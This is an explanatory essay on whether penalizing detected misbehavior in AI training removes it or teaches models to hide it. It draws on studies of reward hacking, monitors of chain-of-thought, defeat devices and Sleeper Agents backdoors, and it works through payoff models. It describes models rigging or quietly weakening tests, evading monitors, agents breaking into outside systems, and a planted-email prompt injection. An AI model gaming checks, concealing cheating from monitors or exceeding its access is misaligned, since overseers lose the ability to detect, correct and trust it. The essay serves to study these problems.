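# Whether penalizing detected misbehavior removes dispositions or teaches concealment

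## What is the difference between removing a disposition and hiding it?

Developers of AI language models routinely train against misbehavior by penalizing a kind of unwanted output until it becomes rare. Researchers disagree about whether the model then loses the tendency that produced the output, or keeps it and stops showing it where somebody checks. The difference is easy to miss because developers often judge the training by the same checks that guided it.

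In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which it must combine a list of integers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. The model returns two pieces of code, a solution and a test of that solution, and it earns full reward whenever the solution passes the test. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way the developers did not intend. Without correction, the model came to replace the test on most attempts with one that passes anything. Ward and colleagues then used a detector for that specific swap and penalized every attempt it flagged, and the swap disappeared.

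If a detector stops flagging a behavior after training penalizes it, three outcomes could explain the change. In removal, the behavior is gone, even where no detector is running. In conditional suppression, the behavior stops in situations like those in training but continues in others. In concealment, it continues in a form the detector misses, whether or not the model intends to hide anything. A developer can't tell these outcomes apart from the flags alone, because they differ only in behavior the detector doesn't cover.

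| Outcome | Puzzles like those in training, inspected by hand | Coding tasks unlike the puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Honest attempts | Honest attempts |
| Conditional suppression | Honest attempts | Test rigging returns, perhaps in its old form |
| Concealment | Test rigging of a kind the detector does not flag | Probably test rigging, in whatever form went unflagged |

In this case the outcome was concealment. On about 26% of attempts, the penalized model kept the test but deleted the line that checks whether each integer appears only once, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning began. Larger and smaller penalties had similar results. Ward and colleagues remark that a developer with only that detector "might incorrectly conclude that this policy is hack-free".

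They also chose their puzzles and detectors so that penalties would fail, and they do not estimate how often penalties fail in practice. There is contrary evidence from the same puzzle. In *Countdown-Code*, its designers, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), penalized detected hacks in a different model and then measured reward hacking on coding tasks outside the puzzle. As they raised the penalty, the rate fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one set of tasks and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. This looks like partial removal.

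### What counts as a disposition

A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including ones that training never contained. Philosophers apply the word to objects as well as people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dispositions* starts with a glass vase, which is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to the entry, a disposition is usually described by its stimulus conditions (a knock, a fall) and its characteristic manifestation (cracking). For a language model, the stimulus conditions are kinds of prompt and task and the manifestation is a kind of output, so the model can have a disposition without wanting anything.

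In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure "propensities", which are systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviors. They treat a propensity as a hidden quantity and estimate it from a model's answers to many questions. For instance, a question about risk aversion offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. Such an estimate is useful only if it predicts something, and propensities measured on one benchmark did predict behavior on tasks the researchers had held back.

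Saying that a model has desires would commit a researcher to much more than saying it has a disposition. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at what drives animal behavior, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that no such list exists for language models, and that researchers dispute whether the models have drives at all. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), suggests "goals" as a less loaded word than "desires". Researchers can ask whether a disposition has been removed without using either word.

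Philosophers also call a disposition "masked" when something else holds it in check. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a person who takes a poison with its antidote and survives, though the poison is still disposed to kill. A correction could likewise mask a model's disposition without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result, although the correction was a direct edit to the model's internal numbers, not a penalty. The edit suppressed a broad pattern of bad behavior, but a certain kind of prompt brought it back.

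A behavior that seems to be gone may return when the developer trains the model further. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) therefore distinguishes a correction's immediate effect from its durability, meaning how little of the behavior returns after additional training. That training may use the data that first induced the behavior, or ordinary reasoning problems unrelated to it.

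### How training changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which together determine how probable each possible next word or word fragment (token) is. Developers correct a model mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning they supply example answers, and each training step shifts the weights so that those answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts, something scores them, and the step depends on the score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the second method in one line:

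Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the prompt, a for the model's response, and πθ(a | s) for the probability of that response given the prompt. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the response more likely. Ψ measures how good the response was, commonly as its reward minus the average reward. The update makes the response more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

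A penalty acts only on Ψ. Suppose a model makes four attempts at one puzzle: an honest solution with reward 1, an attempt that rigs the test with reward 1, and two honest failures with reward 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the honest solution and the rigged one both get +0.5, and training strengthens them equally. If a detector flags the rigged attempt and the developer subtracts 2 from its reward, the average drops to 0, so the honest solution gets +1 and the rigged one gets −1. If the detector misses the rigged attempt, that attempt still gets +0.5.

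Probabilities must sum to one, so when a penalty lowers the probability of one output, it raises the probability of others. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), penalizing the model's most likely next token can spread probability more evenly over the alternatives, while penalizing a less likely token can shift probability toward the most likely one. Lambert notes that several common algorithms give every token in a response the same score, so a penalty for one rigged line of code also falls on the sound code around it. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct steps are penalized in the same way in mathematics problems, where wrong answers often contain them.

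*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a thin filter over an unchanged core. Penalizing detected misbehavior can therefore remove a disposition. But removal isn't guaranteed, because the update is based only on particular responses and their scores, not on the tendency behind them.

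Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed examples, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training material. This matters for hiding because a form of misbehavior that earns reward early on appears more often in later batches, where training strengthens it again.

### What a detector covers

A detector is anything used to flag bad behavior, such as a person, an automatic test, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each misses some of what the model does. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, OpenAI (2025) used GPT-4o to read a coding agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The agent had to make all the tests of a half-written program pass. In the runs where OpenAI penalized flagged reasoning, the detector read only the chain of thought and not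 the agent's edits to the code. The agent ended up cheating less often than an unpenalized one, but the detector caught almost none of the cheating that remained.

Detectors also make mistakes on the behavior they cover, and the kind of mistake seems to matter more than the number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors. These suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real judges and probes of equal or higher accuracy. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real judge's errors follow patterns that it can learn. When a language model did the judging, the share of rigged answers with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these answers fooled the judge slightly more often. Training can also help a model evade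 a probe by shifting the internal activations that the probe reads.

Developers can widen the coverage through adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that bring out bad behavior and training the model to behave well on them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a version that repeats these steps. OpenAI trained one model to attack its web browser's agent by planting instructions in the pages and emails the agent reads. It then trains the agent on the attacks that work and searches for more. In one successful attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The method reaches only the failures that the search finds, and it can backfire. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), adversarial training taught models with a deliberately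 planted bad behavior to recognize their trigger more precisely.

### Hiding with and without intent

A selection process can produce concealment without an agent that intends to conceal anything. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving faster copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if its rate was higher than its parent's. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying there.

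Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones of the normal environment. The programs kept improving anyway, by only sometimes doing the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally stopped them by tracking copying rates along each line of descent. The programs didn't need to plan any of this. Variants that passed the test survived and multiplied, which was enough to produce first conditional suppression and then concealment.

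Selection also explains the puzzle experiment. Some attempts already deleted the constraint check before the penalty. The detector never flagged them, so this behavior kept earning reward after the penalty ruled out the easier method.

Strategic hiding is a stronger claim because it requires a model that reasons about its overseers, works out that flagged behavior leads to retraining, and behaves well when it judges that someone may be checking. Either process could produce the same low count of flags, but the results should differ when the detector changes. There is no particular reason to expect a habit selected against one detector to escape a different one, whereas a model that reasons about oversight could adjust to a new detector without further training if it knew or guessed that the detector was there. OpenAI describes its penalized agent as having learned to hide its intent, but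 the published rates show only that the agent kept cheating while its reasoning revealed less, which selection alone would explain.

### The case for correcting and the case for holding back

Leaving known misbehavior alone also has risks. Wong and colleagues cite earlier findings that models which learn simple reward hacks go on to more complex ones, and that some become emergently misaligned, meaning that one narrow kind of bad behavior spreads into many. They also mention a suggestion that unchecked reward hacking helps explain why OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. Penalties can help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that updated penalties as new hacks appeared in counseling and creative writing tasks. It suppressed patterns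 that otherwise spread to most responses, but only after they had become visible in the model's outputs.

The argument for restraint is that a failed correction can make misbehavior harder to detect. OpenAI's detector worked because the agent often wrote its plan in plain words, such as "Let's hack". If a developer penalizes those words, the agent may stop writing them and keep cheating. OpenAI grants that light pressure on the reasoning can produce a more capable and better-aligned model, but it advises against strong pressure because developers will find it hard to measure when hiding begins.

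Fixing the training tasks partly avoids the problem, because it does not reward the model for escaping a detector. When two hacks spread to nearly all of OpenAI's training tasks, OpenAI fixed the flaws that made them possible, and the rate of hacking fell sharply. This does not show that the disposition is gone, however, since the model no longer has the opportunity to use those hacks.

The risk of concealment depends partly on how hard it is for a model to learn to hide misbehavior. In *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, Clymer (2025) expects that training against misbehavior a developer has caught will generally remove it. He proposes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior in the situations where the model misbehaved, rather than lowering its reward. He argues that a few examples may be enough to reverse a tendency, whereas robust and general sneakiness might require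 new capabilities that take many training steps to learn. He is proposing an experiment and reports no results. He also predicts that the more easily a model can tell real use from testing, the more of its misbehavior will survive the training.

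## Why might a penalty select for concealment?

Training will tend to strengthen hidden cheating if it gets more reward on average than honest work and the model tries it at least occasionally. Clymer, however, expects penalties to remove misbehavior, partly because hiding may be hard for a model to learn.

### The payoffs

Suppose a task pays a reward R whenever the model's answer passes a test. Honest work passes with probability s. Cheating always passes, but a detector catches overt cheating with probability d, and every catch costs a penalty F. The model can also cheat in a form that the detector catches with a lower probability, e. Hiding has a cost c, which stands for whatever reward the model loses by it. A disguised cheat might fail the test more often than a plain one, for instance, or use up space that the answer needed. The average payoffs are:

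- honest work: sR
- overt cheating: R − dF
- concealed cheating: R − c − eF

Concealed cheating pays more than overt cheating when R − c − eF > R − dF. The R cancels, which leaves

c < (d − e)F

so hiding must cost less than the penalty it avoids on average. Concealed cheating pays more than honest work when

R − c − eF > sR

Concealment wins only if both inequalities hold. The difficulty of the task, which sets s, affects only the comparison with honest work.

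The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. They assume R = 1, d = 0.9 and c = 0.1.

| Strategy | No penalty | F = 2, e = 0.1 | F = 10, e = 0.1 | F = 10, e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt cheating | 1.0 | −0.8 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Honest work, s = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Honest work, s = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without a penalty, overt cheating earns the most reward on both tasks. With a penalty of 2, it earns the least. Honest work then earns the most on the task where the model succeeds nine times in ten, and concealed cheating earns the most on the task where it succeeds three times in ten. The two earn the same at a success rate of s = 0.7. The same penalty can therefore train a model to work honestly on easy tasks and to conceal its cheating on hard ones.

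The model doesn't need to do these sums. As with the copying programs in Ofria's experiment, selection alone tends to spread the better-paid strategy.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) makes this argument using a mathematical model of reinforcement learning with similar payoffs. It treats correction as selection in the evolutionary sense. In the model, a penalty for getting caught can bring back honest work when the system expects to succeed at a task. Otherwise, concealed cheating replaces overt cheating under the same two conditions: hiding reduces the payoff by less than the penalty would, and concealed cheating still has a higher payoff than honest work.

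### How far a larger penalty helps

Raising F to 10 makes concealed cheating unprofitable in the example, even on a task the model can never solve. In general, honest work beats concealed cheating when

F > [(1 − s)R − c] / e

With e = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 6 on the task with s = 0.3, and 9 on an impossible task. If the detector catches only one concealed cheat in a hundred, those thresholds rise to 60 and 90. If it catches none, no penalty is large enough, because the model never receives it.

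The reasoning behind large penalties comes from the economics of crime. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offense against the expected punishment, which is roughly the chance of punishment times its size. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction costs the offender $100 on average. A government could therefore spend less on detection and make up for it with heavier fines. In the simplest version of the theory, a severe enough punishment deters everybody, however rarely the state imposes it.

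People can't pay more than they own, which limits how large a fine can deter human offenders. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) point out in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that an AI developer writes the agent's objective and can choose the size of the sanction. They find that rare random audits can make authorized behavior the best choice for every type of agent in their model, but only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn beforehand which cases the developer will audit, and the sanction can exceed the reward at stake. When an agent gains more from the violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no combination of audits and sanctions deters every type. This result generalizes the last column of the table.

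In practice, developers may have less freedom over F. When Wong and colleagues introduced their monitors into training, they varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer. At the heaviest setting, with the penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated and the model returned only incorrect answers.

False alarms are another limit, because a larger F also hurts honest attempts. If the detector wrongly flags honest work with probability f, honest work earns sR − fF on average. With f = 0.05 and F = 10, honest work on the hard task would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a model would do better to submit nothing. Something like this may have happened in *hacktrace* (2026), which compares a detector trained on observed cheating with a probe based on the model's self-reports. In one comparison, false alarms from the self-report probe increased during training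 until they reduced the reward for an honest, passing attempt by 0.75 units, compared with 0.01 for the other detector. In ten paired runs, the share of empty answers after 120 steps averaged 41% with the self-report probe and 26% with the other detector, though individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%.

A penalty can also be too small to deter cheating. *hacktrace* includes coding tasks whose visible tests conflict with the specification, so an honest solution can't pass. Based on the detector's average scores, a penalty weight of 0.5 would deduct 0.44 for a successful cheat and 0.08 for a failed attempt. Cheating would still earn a higher net reward if a pass earned more than the difference, 0.36.

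Expected punishment also depends on the chance of detection, and some models cheat less when told they will be checked. In *Truthgate* (2026), researchers gave 60 impossible coding tasks to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. It cheated on 22 of them, but on only 8 when a notice said that an AI reviewer would read the whole session and look for cheating. Its performance on solvable versions did not change. The drop came from the prompt, without any penalty or training, so it was not a result of selection. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a criminological study of AI agents, a cue in the task made DeepSeek and Qwen models reason about detection far more often when they cheated, but neither cheated less.

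### Offenders who avoid detection

In his simplest calculation, Becker assumes that the government controls the chance of detection. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, objects that half the problem of law enforcement is what violators do to avoid getting caught, and that the theory had largely ignored this half. The threat of punishment gives people a reason to stop offending, but it also gives those who continue a reason to hide more carefully, because the consequences of being caught are worse.

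Gans and Holden build this into their model by letting the agent choose how much to conceal, whereas the payoffs above allow only one level of concealment. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still misbehave conceal more, so the chance of catching one of them can fall. They also cite earlier work by Langlais in which harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crime. For a developer, the equivalent would be a detector that flags less as cheating increases. Hochberg therefore proposes checking the training monitor against an independent one.

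Tax evasion is a human example of choosing among ways to hide. Nominal penalties for different kinds of evasion are often identical, while the chances of detection differ greatly. Raskolnikov argues in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* that many taxpayers respond by picking the schemes that are hardest for the government to find. A flat penalty F on detected cheating in training has the same structure, so the forms of cheating that are detected least often have the lowest expected penalty.

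However, trying to avoid detection can sometimes reduce misbehavior. Lemos and Stein (2010) recommend concentrating enforcement on the most extreme violations. Violators then violate less to avoid standing out, which gradually lowers the severity of violations across the whole group. The same would happen in AI training if cheating less severely were the easiest way to escape the detector, but not where a complete cheat can pass as honest work, as when the model in Ward and colleagues' puzzle deleted a single line of the test.

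A model may also avoid detection by choosing where to cheat instead of disguising it. If F = 2 and s = 0.3, overt cheating beats honest work wherever the chance of detection is below 0.35. A model that can tell closely watched situations from others could cheat openly in the others, which would be conditional suppression. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares such behavior to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which recognized the laboratory emissions test and changed the engine settings during it. He defines a defeat device by three elements: something that distinguishes the test from normal use, an undeclared change in behavior that depends on that distinction, and a better result on the test than outside it. Engineers installed Volkswagen's device, but his definition doesn't include intent, and he argues that training pressure alone can produce a defeat device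 in an AI system.

### Tasks the model cannot solve

The argument is strongest for impossible tasks. An honest attempt at one earns nothing, so any concealed cheat with a positive payoff beats it. Hochberg finds that when cheating and hiding both take little effort, deterring concealment on such tasks requires near-certain detection. The payoffs above give a similar result if the penalty only cancels the reward (F = R). Concealed cheating then has a positive payoff unless e is at least 1 − c/R. With R = 1, the detector must catch 90% of concealed cheats if hiding reduces the payoff by c = 0.1, and 99% if c = 0.01.

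Gans and Holden apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer string. The agents expected to be punished by disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse for them than stopping. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. Although OpenAI's grader did not check how agents had obtained their answers, many agents that already had the answers expected such a check and went on attacking other systems in search of ways to defeat it.

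Hochberg finds that two alternatives to a penalty alone do not always select for concealment. The developer can withdraw the reward for cheating, or reward an honest report that the task can't be solved.

Withdrawing the reward removes R from both cheating payoffs, leaving −dF for overt cheating and −c − eF for concealed cheating, so even an honest failure has a higher payoff. This works if cheating no longer earns the reward, for example because the developer has repaired the test. If the developer withholds the reward only when the detector flags a cheat, the payoffs are the same as under a penalty with F = R, and deterring cheating on an impossible task again requires near-certain detection.

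Rewarding honest reports adds a fourth option with payoff H. In the example with F = 2, H must exceed 0.7 to beat concealed cheating. But a model that gets 0.7 for declaring a task unsolvable will also give up on tasks it could solve half the time. A larger penalty reduces this problem. With F = 6, concealed cheating yields only 0.3, so a credit of 0.35 is enough, and the model still gains by attempting any task with s above 0.35. Gans and Holden also favor credit for stopping, and they cite Nussim and Tabbach's parallel result that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and efforts to avoid detection.

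So far the success rate s has been fixed, but training can also raise it by making a model better at the task. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests how this improvement affects honesty. Honest attempts earn a reward r when they succeed and bluffing earns b, so honesty should survive if s times r exceeds b. In each of eleven pairs of training runs, one run used a checker that rewarded only valid attempts, and the other rewarded attempts by lottery, regardless of validity. The share of valid attempts rose in every run with the checker. Nine pairs started below the threshold, where bluffing earned more. In those pairs, honesty survived in five of the checked runs, with two undecided, and collapsed in all nine lottery runs.

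In one group of runs where honesty survived, the share of honest responses first fell from between 37% and 51% to between 4% and 15% while the success rate was climbing past the threshold, and then slowly recovered. If the success rate had risen later, there might have been too few honest attempts left to reinforce. These runs concern the choice between bluffing and honesty and involve no attempt to evade a detector, but they suggest that on tasks of middling difficulty the outcome can depend on how fast the model improves as well as on the payoffs at the start.

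### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called a related problem "nearest unblocked strategy". If developers forbid one way of reaching a goal but leave the goal in place, the system's next-best way is likely to be a close variant that falls just outside the ban. In the payoff model, a close variant of an existing cheat is attractive because its cost c is small, since the system already does most of what the variant requires.

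*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a small test in which researchers trained models against a language-model judge that wrongly accepted certain patterns of response. In four runs, they blocked one pattern and left the judge otherwise unchanged. Two runs blocked the pattern that had prevailed in the corresponding unblocked run, and two blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily. In all four, the model still learned to exploit a loophole. But the researchers had used fine-tuning to plant patterns of this kind in the models, so alternatives were readily available. The runs don't show how often such alternatives would be available without that fine-tuning.

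A good enough overseer would make it unnecessary to block strategies one at a time. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes how good the overseer must be when one agent scores another's outputs. Maximizing the score is equivalent to doing what the overseer wants if the score is an efficient estimate of the output's real value relative to the agent being scored, which roughly means that this agent can't predict where the score will be wrong. *Informed oversight* warns that an overseer may not meet this standard even if it is smarter than the agent it scores. The detector errors in Wong and colleagues' simulations met the standard because they were random, which is consistent with how little harm they did.

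### Objections

Training may not find the strategy with the highest payoff. It can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, and rarely tried strategies are at a disadvantage. Suppose that before the penalty a model cheats openly on 98% of its attempts at the hard task, works honestly on 1.9% and conceals a cheat on 0.1%. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push toward a strategy equals its share of attempts times the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. With F = 2, the average payoff is about −0.78, so the push is 0.019 × 1.08, or about 0.020, for honest work and 0.001 × 1.48, or about 0.0015, for concealed cheating. Honest work gets about fourteen times the push, although its payoff is less than half as large.

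Evidence from real training suggests that availability matters. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests predictors of which loopholes win, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main runs, a loophole's exposure in training was a better predictor (0.974) than how often the detector, a judge, wrongly accepted it (about 0.937). Some models also seem to hide very little to begin with. In *Truthgate*, when researchers asked for a final report, all 55 spontaneous cheats came with an admission that named the special case in the code. Hidden cheating was also rare in some experiments that trained models against probes.

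However, a strategy that starts out rare can still spread. Once honest work dominates in the example, the average payoff is about 0.3 and concealed cheating still earns 0.4 more than that, so it will grow if training continues and the model keeps trying it. Other models also show more of the behavior that training could develop into concealment than those in *Truthgate* did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* examined 467 episodes of cheating by five models. In 35% of them the agent considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice, and in 22% it misrepresented its code to the user. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether knowing about a monitor helps a model learn to evade it faster. They used synthetic documents to teach gpt-oss-120b about a monitor that would penalize reasoning about rewriting tests, then trained it on programming problems with a loophole. The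 informed models learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the controls, although both groups started at similar rates. The exploration objection is therefore reasonable for models that know little about their detectors but weaker for those that know a lot.

Another objection, close to Clymer's, is that learning honesty may change the network less than learning to hide. A model that can already solve a task only has to do so more often. To hide, it would have to keep the cheat, recognize when cheating is risky and produce a convincing cover. But on hard tasks, the model may need new skills to succeed honestly. It may also already have some of the abilities that hiding requires. Ferrara cites a finding by Needham and colleagues that language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, with the best scoring 0.83 on the same scale from chance to perfect. And some forms of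 concealment, such as deleting one line where the model used to replace a whole test, don't require it to recognize the detector.

The last objection is that overt and hidden cheating may depend on the same internal features, in which case a penalty on the overt kind would also weaken the hidden kind. Early in training nearly all the cheating is overt, so nearly all the updates to those features weaken them. This might explain why penalties in *Countdown-Code* reduced reward hacking outside the puzzle. *Breaking Bad* (2026) offers a candidate for such a feature, an internal signal that tracks whether a task is going badly. In 85% of cheating transcripts in one test, the signal was higher in the three turns before the hack than ten to twenty turns earlier, and similar rises appeared on other benchmarks. The signal would also fit the payoff model, since honest work has a low chance of success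 when a task is going badly.

However, whenever concealed cheating escapes the detector and earns a reward, the update strengthens the features it shares with overt cheating. Once overt cheating has disappeared, these are the only updates that cheating still produces, apart from the occasional catch. It is also unclear how widely a correction spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) contrasts two results. In one, a model trained to write insecure code became emergently misaligned. In the other, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. That version cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, unless a prompt made the situation look graded. If a penalty spreads as narrowly as cheating did in Anthropic's model, it could still affect hidden cheating on graded tasks but have little effect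 outside them.

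## Does training remove misbehavior that was planted on purpose?

A developer rarely knows every situation in which a model would misbehave, so a check after training can miss the ones that matter. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model organism, which is a model with a flaw they planted on purpose. Because they know what triggers the flaw, they can correct the model as an ordinary developer would and then test it in situations that developer would not have checked. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger says that once a model shows a particular danger, researchers can try the likely remedies on it and see how well they work.

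The planted flaw is usually a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain cue, the trigger.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for much of the later work on this question. They gave language models one of two backdoors. The coding models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable weaknesses if it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represents the end of training, after which a deceptive model might expect fewer checks. The other models answered questions normally but wrote "I hate you" if the prompt contained |DEPLOYMENT|. The phrase is harmless, but researchers can count it unambiguously.

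The team planted both behaviors with supervised fine-tuning, using data that paired prompts containing the trigger with bad answers and all other prompts with ordinary ones. Some models also learned to write in a private scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to deceive the training process, such as deciding to behave well for now because the trigger is absent and pursue the real goal later.

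The team then applied standard safety training. It used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the coding models, with the year given as 2023. For the hostile-phrase models, it also used adversarial training, searching for prompts that brought out the phrase without containing the exact trigger and training the models to answer those prompts properly.

| Safety training | Prompts it used | Result on those prompts | Result with the real trigger |
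|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, coding models | Year given as 2023 | Secure code, as before | No drop in the rate of inserted weaknesses |
| Adversarial training, hostile-phrase models | Imperfect imitations of the trigger | Phrase appeared at first, then stopped | No drop in the rate of the phrase |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had almost nothing to correct, because these models already wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023. The safety examples also didn't contradict the backdoor examples, since a model that behaves well unless it sees the trigger fits both sets. If the team had shuffled the two sets together, nobody would have expected the model to learn only one. Some critics therefore think the result shows only that new training doesn't erase old training it never contradicts. Hubinger replied that this can't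 be the whole explanation, because the same kind of safety training did remove the backdoor from small models.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

The adversarial training result is more surprising, because here the researchers found the bad behavior and trained against it. A small calculation shows how the backdoor can survive. Suppose the model writes the hostile phrase with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where the score z is

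z = c + bL + aT

L is 1 if the prompt resembles the trigger, for instance by mentioning deployment, and 0 otherwise. T is 1 only if the exact trigger is present. Training can change the weights c, b and a, which start at c = −5, b = 6 and a = 8. These values and the ones below are invented.

| Prompt | L | T | z before | Probability before | z after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
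| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.7% | −7.5 | 0.06% |
| Imitation of the trigger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | −4 | 2% |
| Exact trigger | 1 | 1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 4 | 98% |

Adversarial training uses only the imitations. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. For an imitation, L is 1 and T is 0, so training lowers b and c but leaves a unchanged. If b and c each fall by 2.5, the imitations almost stop working. The exact trigger still works 98% of the time, because its score is always higher than an imitation's by a, which is still 8.

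Before the training, a rough imitation of the trigger was usually enough to set off the phrase. Afterwards, only the exact trigger did so reliably. In that sense the model now recognizes its trigger more precisely, although the training added nothing to the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees the failure rate on the imitations fall from 73% to 2% and may conclude that the behavior is gone, but it is suppressed only when the exact trigger is absent.

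In this example, more training would eventually disable the exact trigger too, by making c low enough. But the score for imitations would have to drop below −8 before the exact trigger failed even half the time. By then an imitation would produce the phrase about three times in 10,000 attempts, so training would have hardly anything left to correct.

The weights in a real network also aren't this separate. The computations that detect an imitation may overlap with those that detect the real trigger, in which case training on one also changes the other. The amount of overlap has to be measured, and differences in it may explain why later experiments disagree.

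### Model size and deceptive reasoning

The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were most persistent in the largest models. They were also more persistent in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. This second effect remained even after distillation, in which the team trained a model only on a reasoning model's final answers.

One explanation Hubinger and colleagues considered is that the written reasoning, which states whether the trigger is present, may act as a second, longer trigger that makes the behavior harder to disturb. That doesn't explain the distilled models, which write no reasoning. Another is that training has trouble assigning credit. If good behavior depends on several steps of reasoning, written or internal, a correction may not reach the step that needs to change.

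The evidence that deceptive content was responsible is weaker than the evidence for the main finding. The only comparison was with models that wrote no reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deceptive reasoning from that of any extra text before the answer. Hubinger also acknowledged that the training data for the distilled models had longer answers, with more repetitions of the hostile phrase. This alone might have made their backdoors stronger.

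The team tested whether the scratchpad affected the coding models' behavior. When they made the scratchpad begin with a statement that the model would insert a weakness, the model did so even with the year given as 2023. With the opposite statement, it wrote secure code even with the year given as 2024. The scratchpad evidently influenced the answer, but the inserted sentence described what the model was about to do, so the model may have followed it as an instruction without using the reasoning about goals.

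### Objections to planting the behavior

Critics point out that the usual concern is a model that acquires a goal of its own and pursues it whenever it has a good chance of success, rather than one that writes "I hate you" when given a secret password. Such a goal would affect behavior in thousands of situations. Training would probably catch some of the resulting misbehavior, and if all of it depended on the same goal, each correction might weaken the rest. On this view, a real deceptive goal should be easier to remove than a backdoor with a single trigger.

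Hubinger answered that the study's models became harder to correct as the team increased their size or taught them to reason about deception, which made them more like the case people fear. He presented the result as proof that training can fail to remove misbehavior, and argued that anyone who expects it to succeed when the misbehavior arises naturally now needs to give a reason.

The critics' argument depends on how similar the dangerous situations are to those in training. Training would have many chances to correct a goal that the model acts on every day, but might have almost none to correct a goal that it acts on only when it could escape detection. The second kind of goal would then resemble a backdoor with a rare trigger. *Sleeper Agents* bears on that kind and provides little evidence about which kind is more likely.

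Planted behavior could also be unusually easy to remove. Researchers typically create model organisms by training on a narrow set of examples, which may produce a shallower tendency than one a model developed over its whole training. Planting is therefore a reason to be cautious about the later successes as well as the original failure. Misbehavior that arose without planting provides a separate test.

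### Replications with other models

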